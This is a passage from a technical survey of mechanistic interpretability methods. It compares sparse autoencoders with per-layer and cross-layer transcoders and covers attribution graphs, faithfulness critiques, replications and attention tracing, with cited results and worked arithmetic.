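The decoder directions of an SAE trained on an MLP's output lie in the same space as a transcoder's, since both are directions in which the MLP can write to the residual stream. However, Dunefsky and colleagues point out that a transcoder's encoder vectors lie in the space of MLP inputs, whereas the SAE's encoder was fitted to outputs. If the SAE is trained on the MLP's inputs instead, its encoder takes the same vectors as a transcoder's, but its decoder reconstructs those inputs rather than predicting the MLP's output.

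Keeping the SAE's decoder and training only a new encoder may not work either. For example, an MLP might have one input $x$ and two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1)$, that both add to the same output. The output is positive when $x$ is above 1 or below −1. An SAE can describe this output perfectly with one latent. A single transcoder latent can't compute it, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$ can rise in only one direction. A transcoder needs two latents, with the same decoder direction and opposite encoder directions. The SAE latent might be labeled "$x$ is far from zero", which would fit neither transcoder latent.

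Initialization also differs. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) explain that researchers normally start an SAE with an encoder and decoder that mirror each other, so that it explains some of the variance before training. For a transcoder, which does not have to copy its input, they set the decoder to zero. The transcoder then starts with the same output for every input, so it explains none of the variance before training.

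Training the transcoders also doesn't obviously require less data. Paulo and colleagues trained most of their dictionaries on 8 billion tokens each, within the range that Lieberum and colleagues used for the SAEs in Gemma Scope.

### Interpretability scores and loss

Transcoders' advantage in circuit tracing would matter less if their latents were harder to interpret than SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two in a blind test, in which the rater did not know which kind of dictionary each latent came from. The rater judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents to be interpretable. A difference of three could easily arise by chance in samples of that size. The learning rate had also been tuned only on transcoders, which probably gave them a small advantage. The test supports the claim that transcoder latents are about as interpretable as SAE latents, but not that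 they are more interpretable.

Paulo and colleagues made the stronger claim after a larger comparison. They trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLPs of four small language models, plus plain transcoders on the smallest, Pythia-160M. All the dictionaries used TopK, and dictionaries compared with each other had the same number of latents, the same number of active latents and the same training text. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each latent after reading 40 passages on which the latent was active. It then used the label in two tests:

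- In the *detection* test, it judged whether the latent was active anywhere in a passage.
- In the *fuzzing* test, it judged whether highlighted words were the ones on which the latent was active.

Each test used equal numbers of active and inactive examples, so guessing would score about 50%. Paulo and colleagues also measured each dictionary's delta loss, as a percentage. These are their results with 32 active latents:

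| Model | Fuzzing, SAE / skip transcoder (%) | Detection, SAE / skip transcoder (%) | Rise in loss, SAE / skip transcoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4 / 89.5 | 72.7 / 83.8 | 0.49 / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2 / 85.7 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 1.50 / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 79.6 | 1.60 / 0.53 |

The skip transcoder did better in every row. Its labels also remained more accurate on passages where a latent was only weakly active, which is where labels tend to fail. But its lead in the fuzzing test shrinks from 11.8 points on the smallest model to 4.1 on the largest. The comparison covers only four models from three families, with dictionaries of different widths, so it can't show whether the lead would disappear on a much larger model.

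Plain transcoders on Pythia-160M had good interpretability scores, 85.4% for fuzzing and 78.7% for detection, but substituting them into the model raised the loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the SAE. With 64 active latents, the increases were 1.46% and 0.79%. The plain transcoder oddly got worse with more active latents, so the exact numbers may partly reflect how training went. Only the skip variant had a lower loss than the SAE, and it has an extra matrix that does not count towards its active latents. Its low loss therefore shows that the latents and the matrix together preserve the model's predictions, but not how much the latents preserve without the matrix.

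Another possible weakness is that these averages count every latent once, however often it is active. Quirke and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the transcoder comparison, later found that this can matter a lot when they tested skip transcoders whose latents can only be on or off. These looked at least as interpretable as ordinary skip transcoders in a plain average, but often less interpretable when each latent was weighted by how often it was active. Weighting would probably affect the comparison between SAEs and skip transcoders less, because Paulo and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two kinds of latents were active.

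Experiments on an image generator gave a similar result, with a smaller margin. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs at three depths of the model FLUX.1 [schnell], separately for its image and text streams. The two methods differed only in the encoder's input. At equal sparsity, transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output about as well as SAEs or modestly better in all six cases.

Overall, the results favour skip transcoders for a researcher who needs labelled descriptions of what an MLP contributes. The results are clearest for automated scores on models of up to about 2 billion parameters. Every comparison so far used SAEs on MLP outputs, which makes the test fair but leaves out the residual-stream SAEs that many people use.

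### A model with a known dictionary

Interpretability scores measure whether a person or a language model can label a latent, not whether the model being studied computes with it. For an ordinary model, nobody has a list of the true parts to compare the latents with. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model for which such a list exists.

Korznikov and colleagues' model has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK rule allows only eight to be active at a time, so the output is always a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also easy to label, scoring 0.866 in an automated test in which guessing scores 0.5. The neurons of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605. The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, each with 8,192 latents and eight active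 at a time, as in the MLP itself.

They matched each neuron's true output vector to the most similar decoder direction in each dictionary and averaged the cosine similarities. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions in a space of this size would score roughly 0.24.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Average similarity to true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |

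The SAE did surprisingly poorly, given that the outputs were sparse sums of fixed vectors and it had exactly enough latents to represent every vector. It found a different set of directions that still rebuilt the outputs fairly accurately, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the parts a model uses. The transcoder also partly recovered the input patterns that activate each neuron, with an average similarity of 0.564. An SAE on the MLP's output has no vectors for those patterns.

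The test may favor the transcoder because the sparse MLP, like a transcoder, multiplies its input by a matrix, keeps a few positive values and multiplies the result by another matrix. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also outperformed the SAE when its rule for choosing latents no longer matched the MLP's. They repeated the experiment with four and sixteen active latents and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, using three random seeds each time. The transcoder's similarity score was at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every version.

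That answers only part of the objection. All these versions change how many latents are active or which ones, but each neuron in the true MLP still responds to a single input direction, as a transcoder latent does. An ordinary MLP may compute some of its features in ways that no single threshold can match. Korznikov and colleagues trained a model suitable for a harder test, a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons that imitated the sparse one. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. However, they used this model to study polysemanticity, not to compare the two kinds of dictionary.

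The testbed results are good evidence that predicting a computation identifies its parts better than compressing its output does. The size of this advantage in a language model with billions of parameters is unknown. Even under the testbed's favourable conditions, the transcoder's average similarity was well below 1.

### Where SAEs hold their ground

Paulo and colleagues say in the title of their paper that transcoders "beat" sparse autoencoders. Their interpretability scores support this, but they acknowledge that it holds less well for other uses of a dictionary.

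**Finding known properties.** SAEs and skip transcoders did about equally well at *sparse probing*, the prediction of labelled properties from a few latents, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. Paulo and colleagues found this surprising, because a dictionary scores better on this test when it preserves the information in an activation, which transcoders aren't trained to do. Absorption was about equally common in both, although those measurements were noisy. With results this close, a team that uses its SAEs to find known properties has no reason to replace them with transcoders.

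An SAE on the residual stream decomposes all the information present at a token, including what arrived from earlier layers, while a transcoder covers only what one MLP does. Paulo and colleagues could not adapt SAEBench's unlearning and concept erasure tests to transcoders, because those tests need a dictionary that covers all the information at a position in the stream.

As a partial remedy, they suggest adding the identity matrix to a skip transcoder's $\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{skip}}$, so that its output approximates the whole residual stream after the MLP. But the latents remain the same, and everything from earlier layers still passes through the skip matrix unlabeled. Transcoders have not replaced SAEs for tasks that need the full contents of the stream.

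Paulo and colleagues advise anyone who plans to train several dictionaries on one model to choose transcoders. They cite a finding that residual-stream SAEs on neighbouring layers learn very similar latents, so much of the compute goes to relearning the same things. Their advice applies to what a team trains next and is not a reason to drop SAEs it already has.

In the first Gemma Scope, transcoders are a direct alternative only to the SAEs on MLP outputs, which make up 136 of the 408 SAEs in its complete grids. Transcoders of this kind largely cannot replace the SAEs on attention outputs, because an attention module's output depends on other tokens and the transcoder's encoder takes input from only one.

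In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering a model. They trained 90 SAEs on the residual streams of three language models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. To steer a model, they added a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model generated text. A judge model rated whether the text contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a low rating on any one of them reduces the score sharply.

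Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents. Among those with about 520, it was −0.22, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Wang and colleagues' result shows that higher interpretability scores are a poor basis for predicting that transcoders steer well, but it cannot show that they steer badly, since the study did not test transcoders. Quirke and colleagues found something similar in skip transcoders. They grouped latents by fuzzing score, removed one group at a time and measured the damage to the language model's predictions. The damage was nearly the same for every group except two with very high scores. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer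 Analysis and Steering* (2026) likewise treats steering and reconstruction quality as separate things to measure, on the grounds that latents trained for reconstruction need not be useful for steering.

An earlier version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that steering improved when they picked the latents that most changed the model's confidence about its next token. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. An SAE's interpretability score was almost uncorrelated (−0.069) with its percentage improvement over its own starting score. Because this correlation concerns relative gains, it does not mean that the more interpretable SAEs ended up steering worse.

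No comparison of this kind has yet tested SAEs against transcoders on steering, so there is no good evidence that transcoders have superseded SAEs for it. A team that already has residual-stream SAEs can get much better steering from them, but it has to search through their latents to do so.

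## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Circuits traced through ordinary transcoders tend to be long. A model often strengthens the same piece of information in one layer after another, and separate transcoders learn a separate latent for each repetition, so the circuit contains a chain of near-copies instead of one step. Researchers at Anthropic shortened these chains with the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), a dictionary in which a single latent can write to many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the CLT and the *attribution graphs* drawn with it, which show how the active latents affect one another and the model's output for one prompt. The team trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model, which they call 18L, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

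### One latent, many layers

Let $\mathbf{x}^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{y}^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. A CLT has a set of latents for every layer. Their values $\mathbf{a}^\ell$, and the CLT's estimate of the MLP output, are

$$\mathbf{a}^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\,\mathbf{x}^\ell), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

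A CLT's encoder works like an ordinary transcoder's, but the CLT estimates each MLP's output by summing contributions from the latents of that layer and all earlier layers. In a ten-layer model, a latent at layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10, while an ordinary transcoder latent has one.

Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^\ell - \mathbf{y}^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|\mathbf{w}_i^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big).$$

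Here $\mathbf{w}_i^\ell$ is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are hyperparameters. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts the active latents. Because the penalty depends on the latent's value multiplied by the norm of $\mathbf{w}_i^\ell$, training cannot reduce it by shrinking the value and scaling up the vector by the same factor.

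The extra decoders make a CLT large. A CLT for a 26-layer model such as Gemma 2 2B needs 351 decoder matrices instead of 26. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for 18L had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token on average, and an error of 21.7%.

### Putting the CLT in the model's place

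To see how much of the model a CLT captures, researchers can run the model with the CLT's estimates in place of its MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *replacement model*. Its attention layers work as usual, but errors build up because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that 18L had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, so the figure is not the rate of agreement on ordinary text.

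A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*, which differs in three ways:

1. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head attends to each token, and hold these attention patterns fixed.
2. They do the same with the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide the residual stream.
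3. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly because error terms correct whatever the CLT gets wrong. A badly trained CLT would have larger error terms but still produce an exact match, so the match is no evidence that the CLT has found the model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

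### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms, and the candidate output tokens. An edge gives the amount that one node adds to another's input. From latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ it is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell})^\top\, \mathbf{J}_{\ell}\; \mathbf{e}_t,$$

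where $a_s$ is the value of latent $s$, $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the vector with which it writes at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the encoder vector of latent $t$. The matrix $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the place where $s$ writes to the place where $t$ reads. When no attention head is involved, and with normalisation left out, the edge is just a sum of the dot products that link ordinary transcoder latents.

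Suppose a latent has an activation of 2. Per unit of activation, it writes 0.5 at its own layer and 0.3 at the next layer along the direction that a later latent reads. The edge from the first latent to the later one is $2 \times (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6$. Anything the first latent writes at or above the later latent's layer is excluded, because the later latent reads its input before those writes happen. If the later latent also receives 0.7 from a token's embedding, −0.5 from another latent and 0.2 from an error term, its total input is 2.0, and it is active if its threshold is below 2.0.

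If the later latent were at a different token, reachable only through one attention head with an attention weight of 0.25, the edge would shrink from 1.6 to 0.4, assuming the head leaves the direction unchanged. The graph accounts for the information the head moved, but it treats the attention weight as fixed and doesn't show why it is 0.25.

All these effects are linear because the graph treats every remaining nonlinearity as a constant, apart from the latents' own thresholds.

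### Pruning a graph and scoring it

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\mathbf{A}$ is the matrix of these shares, $\mathbf{A}^2$ contains the influence along two-step paths, $\mathbf{A}^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The total is

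$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}.$$

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

A person still has to interpret the attribution graph. In the graph for an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (NDAG)", three latents respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three by hand into one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. A team that trains another CLT must redo these groupings as well as the labels.

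Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error terms. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes through no error term. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a latent and 20% from an error term. The latent gets half of its input from a token and half from an error term. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5)/1.8$, or about 0.67.

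### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared their 10-million-latent cross-layer transcoder for 18L with a set of per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of latents. The figures people are most likely to quote come from single prompts.

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders | What the figures describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 | One prompt, an analogy about capital cities |
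| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | One prompt, which the model completes with "telephone" |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | The same "telephone" prompt |
| Agreement with the model's next token | about 50% | lower | A filtered set of many prompts |

The path length is an average over the paths in one graph, not over prompts. The researchers also averaged results over a larger set of prompts (260 for the graph measures). These averages also favoured the CLT, but the researchers published them only as plots. They describe the move from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders as the biggest methodological improvement in the two graph scores.

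Path length probably explains most of why the replacement scores differ so much when the completeness scores are nearly equal. A path counts towards the replacement score only if it avoids error terms at every step, so a longer path has more chances to hit one. If 80% of the input is explained at each of 2.3 steps, the expected replacement score is $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. With 78% at each of 3.7 steps, it is $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 0.40. These are close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt and the match is partly luck. If this explanation is right, the CLT's latents are barely more accurate at each step, and its advantage depends on whether its shorter paths are real.

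Evidence from image models suggests that the gap between CLTs and per-layer transcoders can be small. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) substituted both into an image classifier. CLTs matched or slightly outperformed per-layer transcoders when replacing activations only for the token the classifier uses for its decision, and did about as well as them when replacing activations for all tokens. Both did badly when replacing every layer for every token. The paper still favors CLTs because only they show a latent's separate contribution to each later layer.

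Revisions to the CLT have also brought small gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares a shared budget of active latents across all layers with a separate quota for each layer. At 360 active latents per token, the shared budget raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts. Gains of this size would hardly justify retraining an existing CLT.

### What a CLT costs, and what it does to older suites

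Ameisen and colleagues estimated what it would take to train CLTs on Google's open Gemma 2 models, using Nvidia's H100 chip at half its theoretical speed:

| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | about 3,844 |

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $630 for the smaller model and $11,500 for the larger one. A university group could afford the first easily and the second with some planning. But each estimate covers only one training run and leaves out failed runs, collecting activations from every layer, and labelling millions of latents. CLTs also need far more communication between chips than per-layer transcoders do. In Anthropic's setup, each chip did the same amount of arithmetic for both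 kinds, but CLTs multiplied the network traffic by the number of layers.

For the same training budget, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others. Each CLT latent takes more compute because it has more decoder vectors, but a CLT needs fewer latents to reach a given quality. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training CLTs and building attribution graphs, so groups outside Anthropic don't have to write all the software themselves.

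A team cannot convert its SAEs into a CLT, for the same reasons it cannot convert them into ordinary transcoders. But CLTs reduce an SAE suite's value only a little further, because researchers who needed to trace circuits through MLPs already had a reason to stop using SAEs.

CLTs most directly reduce the value of per-layer transcoder suites, but only partly. Ameisen and colleagues say that the freezing, pruning, visualisation and validation steps all work with per-layer transcoders, and even with raw neurons, and that the resulting graphs still give useful insights. A team that already has a set of per-layer transcoders can therefore draw graphs without training anything new, though the graphs will be longer and have more gaps. Researchers still choose this option. *DifFRACT*, for example, uses ordinary transcoders to trace circuits in an image generator.

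Neurons may be a better alternative to transcoders than Ameisen and colleagues' results suggest. In their tests on 18L, both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons whose weaker activations had been set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reaches a different result on newer models with gated MLPs. It keeps only the most active neurons at each token and, in some versions, adds a learned linear correction to their output. Every version changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did. This does not overturn the 18L result, because the two studies use different models and different rules for choosing neurons, and preserving predictions does not make a circuit readable. But it does weaken the case for training a dictionary when a circuit of neurons would do. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, and uses a language model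 to describe groups of those neurons.

### Whether the graphs show the model's own mechanism

A CLT can predict an MLP's output using a different mechanism from the model's, just as two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods. Researchers call a replacement *mechanistically faithful* when it uses the same mechanism as the original.

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing latents in the real model. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, its graph contains one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. The researchers set the latents for "ends in 6" to the negative of their usual value. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last one. When they suppressed "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

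Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first latent off in the model. This is decent evidence that the graphs indicate which latents matter. However, direct edges are almost certain to pass this test, because with attention held fixed an intervention adds the same vectors that define the edge, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which made the graphs easier to confirm.

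The local replacement model matches the real model less closely as the distance from a change grows. One layer after a change, the two models moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised error was already about 0.4. The errors then compounded from layer to layer, and were worse for the size of the effect than for its direction. Larger dictionaries made this slightly worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation is partly responsible, since normalisation in the real model would keep a disturbance from growing. Per-layer transcoders were more accurate one layer after a change, but their errors also compounded, and did so slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for an effect that crosses most of the model.

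#### Memorised shortcuts

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the field underestimated the challenge of moving from SAEs to transcoders. A transcoder describes how the model computes, and that description can be false. A poor SAE may be unhelpful, but it will not mislead anyone about the computation because it only describes what an activation contains.

Olah's example is a network that takes the absolute value of each input number, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values in each position. A transcoder learns these neurons easily. He then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that responded to this whole input and produced its full output. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three, so training favours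 this shortcut, although the network doesn't treat that input specially.

Penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's removed the memorised latent in this example. Olah presents this as a preliminary note and asks readers to have low confidence in it. He also doubts that a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian perfectly, because superposition adds unwanted clutter to it.

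The argument favors older SAE suites for researchers who only want to know what information is present at some point in the model, because an SAE is less risky than any transcoder for that purpose.

#### Skipped steps

CLTs can also hide part of a model's computation, a risk that Ameisen and colleagues illustrate with an example. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produce a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row. The CLT replaces these with latents at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and avoids broken chains, where a single missing latent prevents a researcher from tracing any further back. But the per-layer graph also contains Copenhagen and Denmark latents that strengthen each other in turn. The CLT's graph doesn't show this exchange, so it omits part of the computation if the exchange also happens in the real model.

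A post on the forum LessWrong, *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, argues that the training objective encourages this, and a paper of the same title brought the argument to the machine-learning conference ICML. Its main demonstration uses a hand-built model that computes

$$(a \ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c \ \mathrm{XOR}\ d),$$

where each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, which together detect whether each pair differs. The second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it gives a positive value only when both pairs differ. The answer takes two steps, and the model cannot produce it without the second-layer neuron.

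Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reconstructed every output perfectly, but its second-layer latents never activated. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table, with four of them detecting the four input combinations for which the answer is true and writing the final answer directly. Someone reading the CLT's circuit would conclude that the model has no intermediate step.

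The penalty does little to discourage such shortcuts. It depends on the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors concatenated, so once a latent is active, writing to more layers adds little to the loss. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a length of 2 when concatenated, so writing to four layers incurs at most twice the penalty of writing to one, while four separate latents would incur four times the penalty.

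The post then looks for the same pattern in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from its first two layers. Both results fit the theory, but they would also appear if the CLT had merged genuine repetitions into early latents, as its designers intended. The post calls this evidence indirect.

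Its most interesting case is the text of the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in general. They were active in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The CLT's graph had no counterpart and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. Two researchers with different dictionaries would therefore disagree about whether the model uses its general knowledge of grammar here. The two dictionaries came from different teams, though, so the difference in method may not be the only reason the graphs differ.

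Readers of the post objected that the CLT may have missed a latent in just this one case. The reply was that the penalty encourages such omissions, and that more case studies were under way. Another reader asked whether the toy CLT gives wrong answers on inputs outside its training set, since an unfaithful circuit matters most when it leads to wrong predictions. The post does not test this. It also acknowledges that a lookup table is much easier to build for 16 possible inputs than for natural language, and that the CLT might even be right about the licence.

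One proposed remedy is to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers, which counts against it as a simple fix. Another proposed remedy is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model with a window of five layers, this would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, which would save substantial compute even if it doesn't improve faithfulness.

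#### A replication on a known circuit

Goodfire, an interpretability company, checked the method on a task that researchers had already partly reverse-engineered. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, it trained a CLT with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 Small and examined prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

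With 79 active latents per token, the CLT predicted 59% of tokens correctly, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. Many influential latents clearly concerned larger numbers, and the method found them without the specialised experiments used in the 2023 study. One surprising latent promoted even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active in phrases such as "pros and cons".

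The circuit found in the replication was less tidy than the known one. The effect of some top latents hardly depended on the starting year, so they could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another latent had an effect only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. Goodfire had selected its latents from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. For now, the replication supports CLTs as a quick way to find relevant parts and gives weaker support to the claim that they recover the model's algorithm.

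### Explaining attention

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as frozen, so they don't explain how those patterns form. Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

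Anthropic published an extension in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly a head attends from one token (the query) to another (the key). Before the final step that turns scores into attention weights, the score is

$$\mathrm{score} = \mathbf{x}_q^\top\, \mathbf{W}_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k,$$

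where $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual stream at the two tokens and $\mathbf{W}_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for that head. If a dictionary splits each vector into latents, a constant and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs. A query latent with value 2 and a key latent with value 3, whose directions give 0.4 when multiplied through the matrix, contribute $2 \times 3 \times 0.4 = 2.4$. With 100 active latents at each token there are 10,000 such pairs, so researchers list the largest ones.

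They also need to know which heads carried a given edge, which CLTs make hard to determine. Information can pass between latents several layers apart through any combination of heads. With eight heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, five layers allow $9^5 = 59{,}049$ combinations, without counting possible stops at other tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and linking only latents in neighbouring layers. They also tried adding SAEs on attention outputs, and tried *multitoken transcoders*, which imitate a whole attention layer, but both options led to larger errors. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, multitoken transcoders give each latent its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns.

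Returning to SAEs removed the linear path through the MLPs, so edges that pass through an MLP again depend on the particular input. But it made attention interpretable. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the latents for aunt and uncle names from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku predicted common aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to latents for "correct answer", and moving those latents to a different option moved the model's answer too. The method still does not explain how tokens compete for a head's attention, and error terms hid part of the process that determines which option is correct.

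The first Gemma Scope has residual-stream SAEs at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which is the type of dictionary Kamath and colleagues' method requires. The suite could therefore still be useful for explaining attention, even though CLTs seemed to supersede it, but nobody has shown that its SAEs are accurate enough. Anthropic has continued in this direction with 2026 work in its Transformer Circuits Thread, which uses the same pairs of latents to study a head that matches rhyming words in poems.

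Other groups have worked on decomposing attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with many small, sparsely active heads. Combined with transcoders, these heads gave a clear graph of how a two-layer model repeats earlier text, though the model was too small to show much else. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses covariances to find interpretable components in the joint query-key space.

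*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its attention heads attend to fewer tokens, then builds attribution graphs with CLTs. Averaged over ten graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original GPT-2. Because this approach changes the model as well as the method, anyone who adopts it would have to check whether dictionaries trained on the original model still fit.

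Ameisen and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that better methods than CLTs would probably follow, and that these might be gradual improvements or "a radically different decomposition approach". Four months later, Anthropic researchers, several of whom had worked on the CLT paper, were building their attention graphs from residual-stream SAEs.

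## Google DeepMind's 2025 probing results and its turn away from sparse autoencoder research

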